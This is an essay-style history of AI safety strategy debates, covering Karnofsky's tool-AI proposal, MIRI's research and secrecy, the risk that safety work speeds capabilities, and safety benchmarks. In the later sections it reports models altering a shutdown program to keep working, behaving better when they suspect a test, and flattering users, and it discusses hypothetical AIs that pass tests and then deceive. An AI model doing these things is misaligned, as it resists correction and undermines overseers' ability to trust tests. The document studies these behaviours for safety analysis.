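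Karnofsky's other main objection was that the Institute had assumed AGI would be an agent. Both an agent and a tool calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool only shows the user the action and its likely consequences. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Nearly all software at the time could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool as well.

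He argued that a tool, unlike an oracle that people hope to keep locked in a box, has no wishes of its own and so has no reason to deceive anyone. People could inspect its reasoning and use it to experiment safely. If they still wanted a Friendly AI, a tool as intelligent as an AGI would help them so much that the Institute's earlier theory would no longer matter.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that such a tool would be much harder to make safe than it sounds. It can't examine every possible plan, so its suggestions depend on which plans its search finds. To cure cancer, it might suggest a DNA sequence that no human could check. If its programmers tell it to give answers people can understand and believe, they give it a reason to influence what people believe.

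Yudkowsky borrowed an example from one of Karnofsky's readers. Somebody asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program convincingly reports that the case is hopeless, because it predicts that the patient will then end his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

He also denied that most software waits for a person's approval before acting. A computer moves data around in memory without its user's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds.

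Yudkowsky thought a team building a tool would need nearly the same skills as a team building a Friendly AI, since both would have to get a program to model the world and understand its users. But he admitted the tool team could skip some of the work if the tool didn't modify itself, and would search less hard for people experienced in "reflective" mathematics, which deals with systems that reason about themselves. Reflection was a large part of MIRI's work the following year, so Karnofsky's proposal was most likely to make MIRI's main line of research unnecessary.

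In the 2011 emails, Tallinn had argued that a tool wouldn't stay a tool for long, because somebody only needed to write a short "master" program that kept asking it for the best next action and then took it. Karnofsky doubted that people would do this with anything dangerous. Connecting Google Maps to a car, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn thought Karnofsky's view required at least 99 per cent confidence that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky thought he would have put his view more reasonably, but accepted Tallinn's summary of it as close enough.

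Karnofsky was partly right, since the first general-purpose AI systems that many people used were chatbots, which mostly just answered questions. But companies soon found it easy and tempting to connect them to web browsers and let them run code. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that traces the idea of tool AIs back to Karnofsky, points out that even an AI that only answers questions might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable.

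Some people had told Karnofsky that a team racing for power would build an agent anyway. He replied that a team so reckless wouldn't use a theory of Friendliness, because it would slow them down. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This was a kind of restraint, though he reached it from the opposite direction to most people who worried about AI. If he was right about reckless teams, safety research helps only teams already willing to go slowly.

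### Could people add safety later?

Amodei and Karnofsky continued the argument with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013, joined by Jacob Steinhardt, GiveWell's other adviser on the subject. According to the transcript (MIRI 2014), they spent much of the conversation on whether AI has to be safe in its basic design or can be made safe afterwards.

Steinhardt saw a trade-off between how much safety research is needed and how early people have to apply it. Designing an AI for safety from the beginning takes the least research, but somebody has to persuade the designers to do it. This was awkward for MIRI, which wanted safety in the basic design but wasn't trying to influence AI developers.

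Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained on data and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that. He worried about the parts of an AI that choose its actions, and above all about any part that can change the AI itself. He thought ordinary testing wouldn't make those parts safe, for two reasons.

One concern was that the risk of error builds up as an AI modifies itself. If each change independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving its goals intact, the chance that they survive 2,000 changes is only about 14 per cent. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by having something like a proof at the core of the AI, though he accepted that its beliefs about the outside world would only ever be probable.

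Another argument was that a superintelligent AI would face situations that nobody could test beforehand. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has made people happy in all of its last 10,000 tests. Its programmers don't realise that it is really trying to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything with pictures of smiling faces instead.

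Steinhardt and Amodei thought this was a very strange AI, with a detailed understanding of why people smile and a crude goal that ignored it. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would break down long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI knew the difference between happiness and a smiley face, and that only the programmers were mistaken.

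He explained this by contrasting beliefs with values. An AI that believes things fall upwards soon finds out it is wrong, but nothing in the world corrects an AI that has the wrong values. Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs might get their facts wrong first and fail harmlessly. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said an AI could work without being safe.

This is Yudkowsky's best argument in the conversation because it doesn't depend on any particular AI design. It gives a reason to expect companies to fix an AI's mistakes about the world more reliably than its mistakes about what people want. But it doesn't show that the answer is mathematics, since people might also correct an AI's values by watching what it does and retraining it.

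Steinhardt expected companies to work on values as well, because they would want AI to do things too complicated to specify by hand. Researchers already had programs that estimated from someone's driving how much the driver minded bumps or slippery roads. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had specified in advance which roads were slippery, and asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky believed that would still be true in 30 years.

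Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems eventually, but he wanted to wait for a better "laboratory", where researchers could experiment on a real AI instead of relying on theory alone. Yudkowsky wanted to know exactly how humans would supervise such an AI, and expected he could explain how any such plan would kill everyone.

They also discussed an AI with no goals. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible but would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. Muehlhauser remarked that they could take many safer approaches if they could convince the whole world to stop building AI. Nobody followed this up, but it matters because MIRI had chosen its research partly by assuming that nobody would slow down, and might have done something quite different with more time.

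### When is early work worth doing?

In July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, considered the timing of such work more generally in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He compared people's view of the future to nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will be like and what would help. He imagined a woman who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI. She would have achieved more by waiting if she then learned that some other danger was worse, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on policies to regulate AI research.

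Some kinds of work are better done early:

- **Setting a course.** A movement that is heading in the wrong direction loses less if it finds out sooner.
- **Self-improvement.** People who learn a skill or gain political influence early have longer to use it.
- **Growth.** Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord also considered serial work, which Yudkowsky had relied on in his argument about economic growth. He agreed that it was a reason to start some research early, but he was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, not decades.

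Ord guessed that specific research done now might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. If both guesses use the same baseline, recruiting people was about a hundred times as valuable as proving theorems. Although these are only guesses, they are a serious objection to MIRI's 2013 decision to do less outreach and more mathematics.

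Ord allowed for exceptions. Early research can show whether a danger is real, and it can give a subject enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. It also helps with fundraising, because supporters lose interest in a movement that stays abstract for too long. This research is useful for its effect on the movement, even if nobody ever uses the results.

Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI thought Ord's advice depended too much on AI arriving late. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared safety work that would help if AGI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in 20 to 70 years. People at the time thought the earlier dates much less likely. But if AGI did come early, only the few people already in the field could have prepared for it, whereas many others would have time to prepare for a later arrival. Because returns diminish, an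 extra researcher contributes more to a problem that fewer people will ever work on.

Cotton-Barratt used the same logarithmic model as in the earlier example of ten more researchers, so the value of a little extra work is inversely proportional to the total that people will do. With *S* for "soon" and *L* for "later", the value of work on early AGI, relative to work on late AGI, is

(*p*<sub>S</sub>/*p*<sub>L</sub>) × (*n*<sub>S</sub>/*n*<sub>L</sub>) × (*r*<sub>L</sub>/*r*<sub>S</sub>).

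Here *p* is the probability of AGI arriving in that period, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total amount of work people will do before AGI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at FHI to estimate the three ratios. The bottom row multiplies each column:

| Ratio | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
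| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Value of work, soon to later | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |

With the median estimates, work on early AGI is about three times as valuable as work on later AGI, although FHI's researchers thought early AGI was less than a quarter as likely. With the most extreme estimates, work on early AGI could be eight times less valuable or 150 times more valuable.

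This model assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that all work grows exponentially from the work already done. Using the median estimates, he then found that work on late AGI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AGI. He concluded that neither kind was hugely better and that the field might be neglecting early AGI. He suspected that people avoided it because they didn't want to look silly. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an AGI with a 1 per cent chance of coming will almost certainly seem to have wasted their time.

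The design of an early AGI is also easier to guess, because people would probably build it with something like existing methods. In 2015 the likely method was neural networks, which Amodei and Steinhardt wanted to study. MIRI's mathematics wasn't tied to any existing method, so it made more sense for a late AGI. But Ord and Cotton-Barratt both thought that, for a late AGI, research was useful mainly if it attracted more people.

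Most people who considered the question still expected superintelligent AI to arrive late. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a $119,670 grant for Cotton-Barratt to study the question further. According to its summary, superintelligent AI is probably many years away and probably won't use an existing architecture.

### What did the early research produce?

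MIRI's 2014 research agenda included the problem of how an AI can trust its successor, under the name "Vingean reflection". The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict exactly what a more intelligent mind will do. An AI that builds a cleverer successor therefore needs some general reason to trust it, and seeking that reason in a formal proof leads to the Löbian obstacle.

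MIRI's researchers made some progress. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published "Logical Induction", which describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet. A program that uses it learns to trust its own future judgements, which avoids part of the difficulty. But the method is far too slow for practical use.

No AI company is known to have used this work to make a neural network safer. Neural networks don't decide what to do by proving theorems, and nobody can find where a network's goals are written down, so there is nothing for such a proof to be about. Companies do use existing AI systems to help train new ones, but they decide whether to trust the new ones by testing them and watching what they do. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that this approach couldn't give even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence.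 Nobody has built one, so his claim hasn't been tested.

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 and concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research. It still gave MIRI $500,000. The next year it gave $3.75 million, partly because an outside expert had been very impressed by MIRI's paper "Logical Induction".

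MIRI itself became pessimistic. It started a different and mostly secret research programme in 2017, and in 2020 it told supporters that the programme had largely failed. In 2024 the last of its mathematicians working on the original kind of problem left to continue that work independently. By then MIRI's leaders doubted that such work would produce important results in time.

People who defend the early research usually credit its ideas and recruits more than its theorems. As early as 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky that he didn't know the Institute's research well, and that its most important contribution by far was to point out the problem. Muehlhauser had counted on the mathematics to attract clever people.

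Paul Christiano is the best example of such a recruit. In 2013 he was developing the result of MIRI's first research workshop. In 2017 he, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained neural networks to do what people wanted by asking people to choose between pairs of short video clips. This was a start on the general problem of using people's choices to learn what they want. Only four years earlier, Yudkowsky had expected that nobody would be working on that problem in 30 years. But Christiano might well have worked on AI safety without MIRI, and Amodei came to the subject as one of its critics. The 2017 work also owed much more to machine learning than to mathematical logic.

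The ideas from early safety research stayed useful for longer than the theorems. In 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes altered the shutdown program so that they could continue. Armstrong and MIRI's researchers had been trying to prevent this behaviour in their work on off switches and corrigibility. People knew from that theory what to look for, but they needed experiments to find out which models did it and how often.

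Experiments can also show whether a remedy works. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from users. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent. This experiment was impossible in 2013 because no such model existed, so Karnofsky was right to expect better conditions for experiments later.

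But the training also made o3 more likely to mention that somebody might be testing it, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of problem with his example of an AI that made people smile, which passed 10,000 tests and then behaved differently once its situation changed.

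## Could safety research bring dangerous AI closer?

In 2011 Amodei suspected that efforts to prevent an AI disaster might help cause one. Wei Dai soon gave a more definite reason to think so, which counted against his own research. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he had introduced a new decision theory in a Less Wrong post in August 2009, and the Singularity Institute considered decision theory one of the more promising parts of Friendly AI.

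### Why Wei Dai stopped

In a comment on the report of the Institute's 2011 workshop, Dai wrote that it seemed "really hard to differentially push for FAI" (Friendly AI). He had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. The only safe topics he could see were ethics and metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophy works), and he didn't think more money would help much with either.

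Dai's worry makes most sense for a design like AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Dai thought AIXI would still fail badly, largely because its decision theory is wrong. If people need a better decision theory to turn such a design into a working AGI, anyone who publishes one removes an obstacle for everyone, including people who don't care about safety. Hardly anyone else was trying to get decision theory right for AI, so Dai thought it could matter a lot whether he and a few others carried on. People usually argue for working in a neglected field because one person can make a difference there, but that difference can also be harmful.

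Defenders of decision theory research answered that an AI could work even with a faulty decision theory, but an AI trusted with great power should have a correct one. Yudkowsky reportedly thought that work on decision theory helped Friendly AI more, relative to how much it helped harmful AI, than work on almost any other problem. The research also attracted talented people to AI safety. Most of the people involved thought decision theory was a very small part of what building AGI would require.

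Dai thought so too, but he had never heard a strong argument for it. He also noticed a double standard. When he suggested improving brain scanners so that people could copy brains accurately instead of building crude imitations, a defender of the Institute objected that careless projects would use the better scanners too. Yet nobody had examined decision theory as strictly before promoting it.

He also argued that research can do harm even if it multiplies the chance of Friendly AI by much more than the chance of unfriendly AI. In his example, work on decision theory makes Friendly AI ten times as likely and unfriendly AI only 1.1 times as likely. If Friendly AI starts with a 0.1 per cent chance and unfriendly AI with a 50 per cent chance, and people find some other safe route one time in five when neither arrives, perhaps through brain emulation, the total chance of a good outcome is about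 10.1 per cent. The research changes the chances of Friendly and unfriendly AI to 1 and 55 per cent, and the total falls to 9.8 per cent. If Friendly AI starts at 1 per cent instead, the same research raises the total from 10.8 to 17 per cent.

The disagreement was partly about how likely anyone was to build a Friendly AI directly. The workshop's participants had estimated a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI written from scratch, Friendly or not, arrived before brain emulation. Dai thought the chance was far lower, because a team would have to solve several very old philosophical problems within a few decades, turn the answers into a design without making mistakes, and finish before anyone else built an AGI.

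Vladimir Nesov, another commenter who worked on decision theory, was about as pessimistic as Dai but wanted the research to continue. He agreed that it might raise the risk in any given decade, but he put the chance that nobody ever builds a Friendly AI at about 97 per cent without the research and 95 per cent with it. He didn't favour waiting for brain emulation, because people who wanted to build AGI quickly could use emulated researchers too. Dai thought emulation would still make the race between Friendly AI and AGI fairer, because Friendly AI is much harder to build and needs a big advantage to win the present race.

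The AI that companies went on to build doesn't use the decision theory Dai and Nesov were arguing about. Dai's fear about decision theory has not come true so far, mainly because neural networks learned to do useful things without anybody solving such problems first.

### A closed team or open publication?

Dai had two objections to doing even apparently safe research in public. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which problems are safe, and work on safe problems leads people to unsafe ones. To work out what humans value, for example, researchers need to define a preference, which leads them to decision theory and then to how an agent should reason about mathematics it hasn't had time to work out. Even if the first researchers are careful, their papers attract others who may care only about interesting results or academic reputation.

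Muehlhauser replied that he and Yudkowsky agreed with all this, and that Yudkowsky was set on a small closed team. This puzzled Dai, because the Institute was encouraging its research associates to publish and was drawing up a public list of open problems. A reader of a draft of that list, *Open Problems*, was also surprised that it was moving away from Yudkowsky's secretive approach. The answer was that the Institute would publish problem definitions that reduced existential risk and hoped not to publish any that increased it. That policy could work only if someone could tell which definitions would do which, and Dai doubted that anyone could. In his own list of strategy questions, Muehlhauser asked which problems were safe to discuss and which might be like the man-made flu that scientists had recently warned could kill half of humanity.

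Another suggestion was that the Institute publish guidelines to steer ordinary AI researchers towards safer topics, since it is easier to persuade people to change topics than to quit. The person who proposed this wasn't sure whether the guidelines should name the most dangerous lines of research. Naming them might put some researchers off, but it would also point others towards them.

Nesov suggested starting the research in the open and making it secret later. An open project makes faster progress and can attract brilliant young mathematicians, and he thought the theory was still too weak to be dangerous. A closed team could take over once people understood what it would have to do. Dai answered that an open research community would not stop when the Institute wanted it to, so the Institute would have to stop encouraging it well before the closed project began.

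Dai was still raising this concern in 2013, when he asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if its work led to a lot of unwanted capabilities research. Muehlhauser passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it in person. Dai's own behaviour supported his argument. He had admitted having trouble stopping work on decision theory, and when someone noticed that he planned to attend a MIRI workshop, he explained that he was human and really curious about what the participants would do.

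By that October, Yudkowsky was no longer keeping the problems to himself. In the conversation transcribed by Open Philanthropy, he said one of his next tasks was to describe many open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook.

MIRI went back to secrecy five years later. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it expected a specific safety benefit from releasing them. Soares worried that clearing up people's confusions about AI would also help them build it. He also wanted researchers to follow their ideas without first wondering whether each one was safe to share.

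Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful, if only because other groups could see its results. OpenAI itself predicted in its charter that it would publish less in future for safety and security reasons. In the discussion *On MIRI's new research directions*, one reader found the policy sensible because, in their view, people do better work when they concentrate on a few things and don't have to explain them to everybody.

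MIRI's secrecy policy probably did little harm or good, since by 2020 MIRI considered the secret programme largely a failure. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the programme's ideas would have helped capabilities researchers. They also couldn't correct its mistakes, and secrecy made it harder for donors and possible recruits to judge the work.

### How much leakage cancels the benefit?

If a project brings a finished safety theory forward by *a* years but also brings AGI forward by *b* years, it leaves more time to spare only if *a* is greater than *b*. Some projects turn out to be irrelevant to safety. If a project has probability *q* of being relevant, and helps capabilities researchers either way, it is worth doing on average only if

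*qa* > *b*.

If there are 10 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, as assumed earlier, an extra year's work by one safety researcher brings the safety theory forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. An extra year's work by an average capabilities researcher brings AGI forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or 53 minutes. Leakage cancels the benefit only if the safety researcher helps to build AGI as much as a thousand average capabilities researchers. If the safety work has only a 1 per cent chance of being relevant, helping as much as ten is enough to cancel it. The threshold falls as the safety field grows, because each new researcher brings the theory forward by less.

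By this calculation, small leaks hardly matter, and a safety researcher who writes slightly useful software has probably still done more good than harm. The danger comes from rare, large leaks, such as an idea that makes AI much more profitable, a researcher who goes on to lead an important AI laboratory, or publicity that persuades someone to start a laboratory.

### Results that serve both purposes

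The most disputed result is the 2017 method of training neural networks on human feedback, in the form of people's choices. Christiano worked on it as a step towards safe AI. OpenAI later applied it to language models, which had learned to continue a piece of text but often didn't do what users asked.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people, then trained them further on people's choices between answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, both stages of extra training together took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train the original GPT-3.

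OpenAI also used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Within a few months, Microsoft had invested billions more in OpenAI and Google had announced a rival chatbot. Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, argued that research on human feedback had therefore helped start a race.

Christiano defended the research in January 2023. He thought it hadn't sped up AI very much, because companies could have made useful chatbots without it, for instance by relying on imitation alone. He argued that if everybody had avoided the method, language models would have kept improving, and somebody would have discovered later how much more useful they could be, causing a more sudden jump. He also thought researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study its failures and develop better methods.

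Some evidence supports Christiano. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, built on an OpenAI model, attracted many paying customers without training from human feedback. Such training mostly made a model's existing abilities easier to use, and it slightly lowered scores on some standard tests. But investors fund useful models, and their money buys the computers for the next model. Since 2022, most improvements in AI have led to further improvements through this investment, rather than through the process I. J. Good described, in which machines design better machines.

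Nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without human feedback, so nobody knows whether the technique brought AGI forward by a week or a year. On the other side of the inequality, human feedback gave companies a practical way to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, but it doesn't solve the problem Yudkowsky raised in 2013 of an AI that pleases people only while it is weak. Someone who thinks that is the main problem will put *qa* close to zero and count almost any acceleration as a loss.

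### People who move to capabilities work

A programme that trains people in safety can't control where they later work. If it trains 20 people and five go to work on capabilities, the other 15 still expand a safety field of 10 people to 25, while the five expand a capabilities field of 10,000 by 0.05 per cent. A programme could look good by this measure of proportional growth even if most of its graduates went into capabilities, provided those graduates were average researchers.

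Amodei's career shows why averages can mislead. He joined OpenAI in 2016 and led its safety team, then directed the research that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, which does a lot of safety research and builds some of the world's most capable AI. Its founders argued that researchers need such models to study the dangers, and that careful people should be among those leading AI development. Dai's question about how to get everyone to stop applies to Anthropic too, because a company that pays for its safety research by selling AI has to keep making better AI.

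MIRI and FHI don't deserve all the blame for this. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu and on deep learning at Google before he joined OpenAI, and he might have led a capabilities team even if nobody had mentioned safety to him. Others moved the opposite way. Christiano, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety research non-profit.

### Publicity and the founding of DeepMind

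The Singularity Summit was the Institute's main way of reaching the public. Yudkowsky, Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil started it at Stanford in 2006, and by 2011 it made a small profit, according to GiveWell's interview. The Institute had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn praised the Summit as a place to discuss and spread the Institute's ideas. He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer, as telling other AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky.

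Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Summit in August 2010, when they were starting DeepMind and looking for money. Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Thiel's investment firm became one of DeepMind's first backers, and Tallinn invested too.

Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. The Institute had assumed that warnings would make people more careful, but a warning that AGI is possible and enormously powerful also gives people a reason to build it, especially if they expect to be more careful than others.

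The Institute helped DeepMind's founders meet an investor, but it isn't clear that DeepMind would have failed without that meeting. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, had run a video-game company and had published well-known research on memory, so he might have found the money elsewhere. On the other hand, few investors in 2010 would fund a company whose stated aim was AGI, and Hassabis had gone to the Summit partly to meet Thiel.

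If DeepMind had started several years later, AI would not have been delayed by as long. The neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 came from the University of Toronto, and the Summit played no part in its success. DeepMind probably had a greater effect on other companies, which started hiring the same researchers and offering them far more money.

### Bostrom's book and OpenAI

The link between *Superintelligence* and OpenAI is better documented, because OpenAI's founders wrote about both. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it in a February 2015 blog post and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

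That May, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. (The email became public in a lawsuit between them.) In December they and several others announced OpenAI.

Altman and the Institute both started from the premise that nobody can halt AI. The Institute concluded that people should work on safety until they could build a Friendly AI, while Altman concluded that a better group should enter the race. *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model of an AI race, gives reason to worry about this, because in most of its cases an extra team makes a disaster more likely. The model doesn't cover a team that enters to make the others more careful, but Altman's plan depended on OpenAI either having that effect or winning.

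Bostrom's book also brought money to safety research. Musk gave FLI $10 million in the same year he helped start OpenAI. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, though by OpenAI's later account the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Some of that money also paid for safety research, including Christiano's.

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funded and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is well placed to know why OpenAI was started, but he was also teasing an opponent who wanted to shut down research like his. Yudkowsky considered OpenAI's launch a disaster for humanity's chances of survival.

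Musk had several reasons to start OpenAI, which makes it hard to assign credit or blame. Hassabis had talked to him about the danger of AI in 2012, two years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and Musk had then invested in DeepMind. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 gave him another reason to want a competitor. He might have started a laboratory without reading Bostrom, and Altman had been interested in AI since he was a student. We can reasonably say only that warnings about AGI were among the causes of both DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody has a good way to estimate how many months or years sooner AGI will arrive because of those warnings.

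The risk that safety research could bring dangerous AI closer is still a serious problem for the strategy. Its supporters expected public campaigning to achieve little and thought research and recruiting were safer. But their books and conferences may have had a larger effect on the speed of AI development than any of their theorems had on its safety.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

By the 2020s many machine learning researchers were working on safety, and they usually measured progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A higher score might mean that researchers had found a way to make AI safer, or only that the model was more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which. They use the title word to mean presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety.

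Ren and colleagues began with the scores of dozens of language models on tests of general abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the researchers combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using a statistical method that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They then checked how closely the models' capability scores matched their scores on a safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the most capable models always do best on the safety benchmark, 0 means capability makes no difference, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse.

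Around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability, according to *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post that accompanied the paper. The results differed a lot between subjects:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people prefer the model's answers | High |
| Truthfulness | High |
| Resistance to a fixed set of misleading inputs | High |
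| Social bias | Low |
| Resistance to attackers who adapt to the model | Low |
| Avoiding flattery and agreement with users' mistakes | Negative |
| Lacking knowledge that would help someone make weapons | Negative |

The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One popular measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is always 99 per cent confident but right only 90 per cent of the time gets a better score, about 0.10, because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated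 highly with capability, but the correlation was low when they measured calibration alone.

A high correlation means that companies would probably get the higher score anyway by building more capable models, so anyone who wants to advance safety relative to capabilities should work on something else. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research* recommends concentrating on problems that larger models don't solve. The correlation doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities research, but a researcher who raises a highly correlated safety score may well have done it by making the model more capable, which is the leakage that Dai feared.

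A correlation across models also can't show what a particular technique does. A new technique could make models more truthful without making them better at anything else, and the truthfulness benchmark would still correlate strongly with capability among models that don't use the technique.

Later models have not always followed the 2024 pattern. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, a more capable model than its predecessor o1, gave false answers to 33 per cent of a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16 per cent for o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Ren and colleagues had used different tests, but the result suggests that nobody should count on truthfulness improving as models get more capable.

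Flattery remained a problem, as expected from the negative correlation. The same month, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. It withdrew the update within days. The company attributed part of the problem to a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that had weakened the signal previously limiting flattery.

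## Has safety research outpaced capabilities research?

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted safety research to outpace capabilities research, so that people would build a safe superhuman AI before a dangerous one. As of 2026, no one has built either, so we can only compare the progress of the two kinds of research.

In the earlier inequality, safety research finishes first if *S*/*s* < *C*/*c*. Counting people and money gives a rough idea of the speeds, *s* and *c*, but nobody knows how to measure the remaining work, *S* and *C*. The invented example assumed that a complete safety theory would take 400 researcher-years. At that rate, the roughly 600 people now doing technical safety research would finish in eight months, but they have already worked for much longer without finishing. The theory may require far more work, most of them may be working on something else, or the steps may have to be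 done one after another, and we can't tell which from a headcount.

### People and papers

The figure of 600 technical researchers comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which also counts about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author listed the organisations they could find and guessed the size of each from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. In 2022, the same author counted 300 technical researchers and 100 others.

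Some of this growth probably comes from more complete counting, because each new version of the count also included organisations that the last one had missed. One reader thought the true number might be 1.5 to 2 times as high. The count also leaves out many people at AI companies who work on safety only part of the time.

Another reader thought safety was falling behind. In the author's model, technical safety staff grows by 21 per cent a year, while the reader guessed 30 to 40 per cent for capabilities, based on the growth of AI companies and machine learning papers. If both are right, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers doubles every five to ten years.

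Conference papers suggest that safety research has grown faster than the rest of machine learning research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to assess the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3 per cent (999 papers) in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. But the number of other papers also grew, from roughly 3,000 to 11,000, so the gap between the two more than tripled.

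The largest group of safety papers, 657 of 2,328, is about interpretability, or working out what happens inside a neural network. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about control, which means preventing harm from an AI that may be trying to cause it. Scheming, deception and control are the subjects closest to what worried people in 2010. Much safety research appears only in preprints and blog posts, which may partly explain why those counts are so low.

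Published papers also make safety's share of the work look bigger than it is. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety*, classified the publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety results on a separate site that he hadn't searched. They also thought the method was hopeless, since companies rarely publish research that improves their best models but are often willing to publish safety work. The conference count similarly omits capabilities research that companies keep secret.

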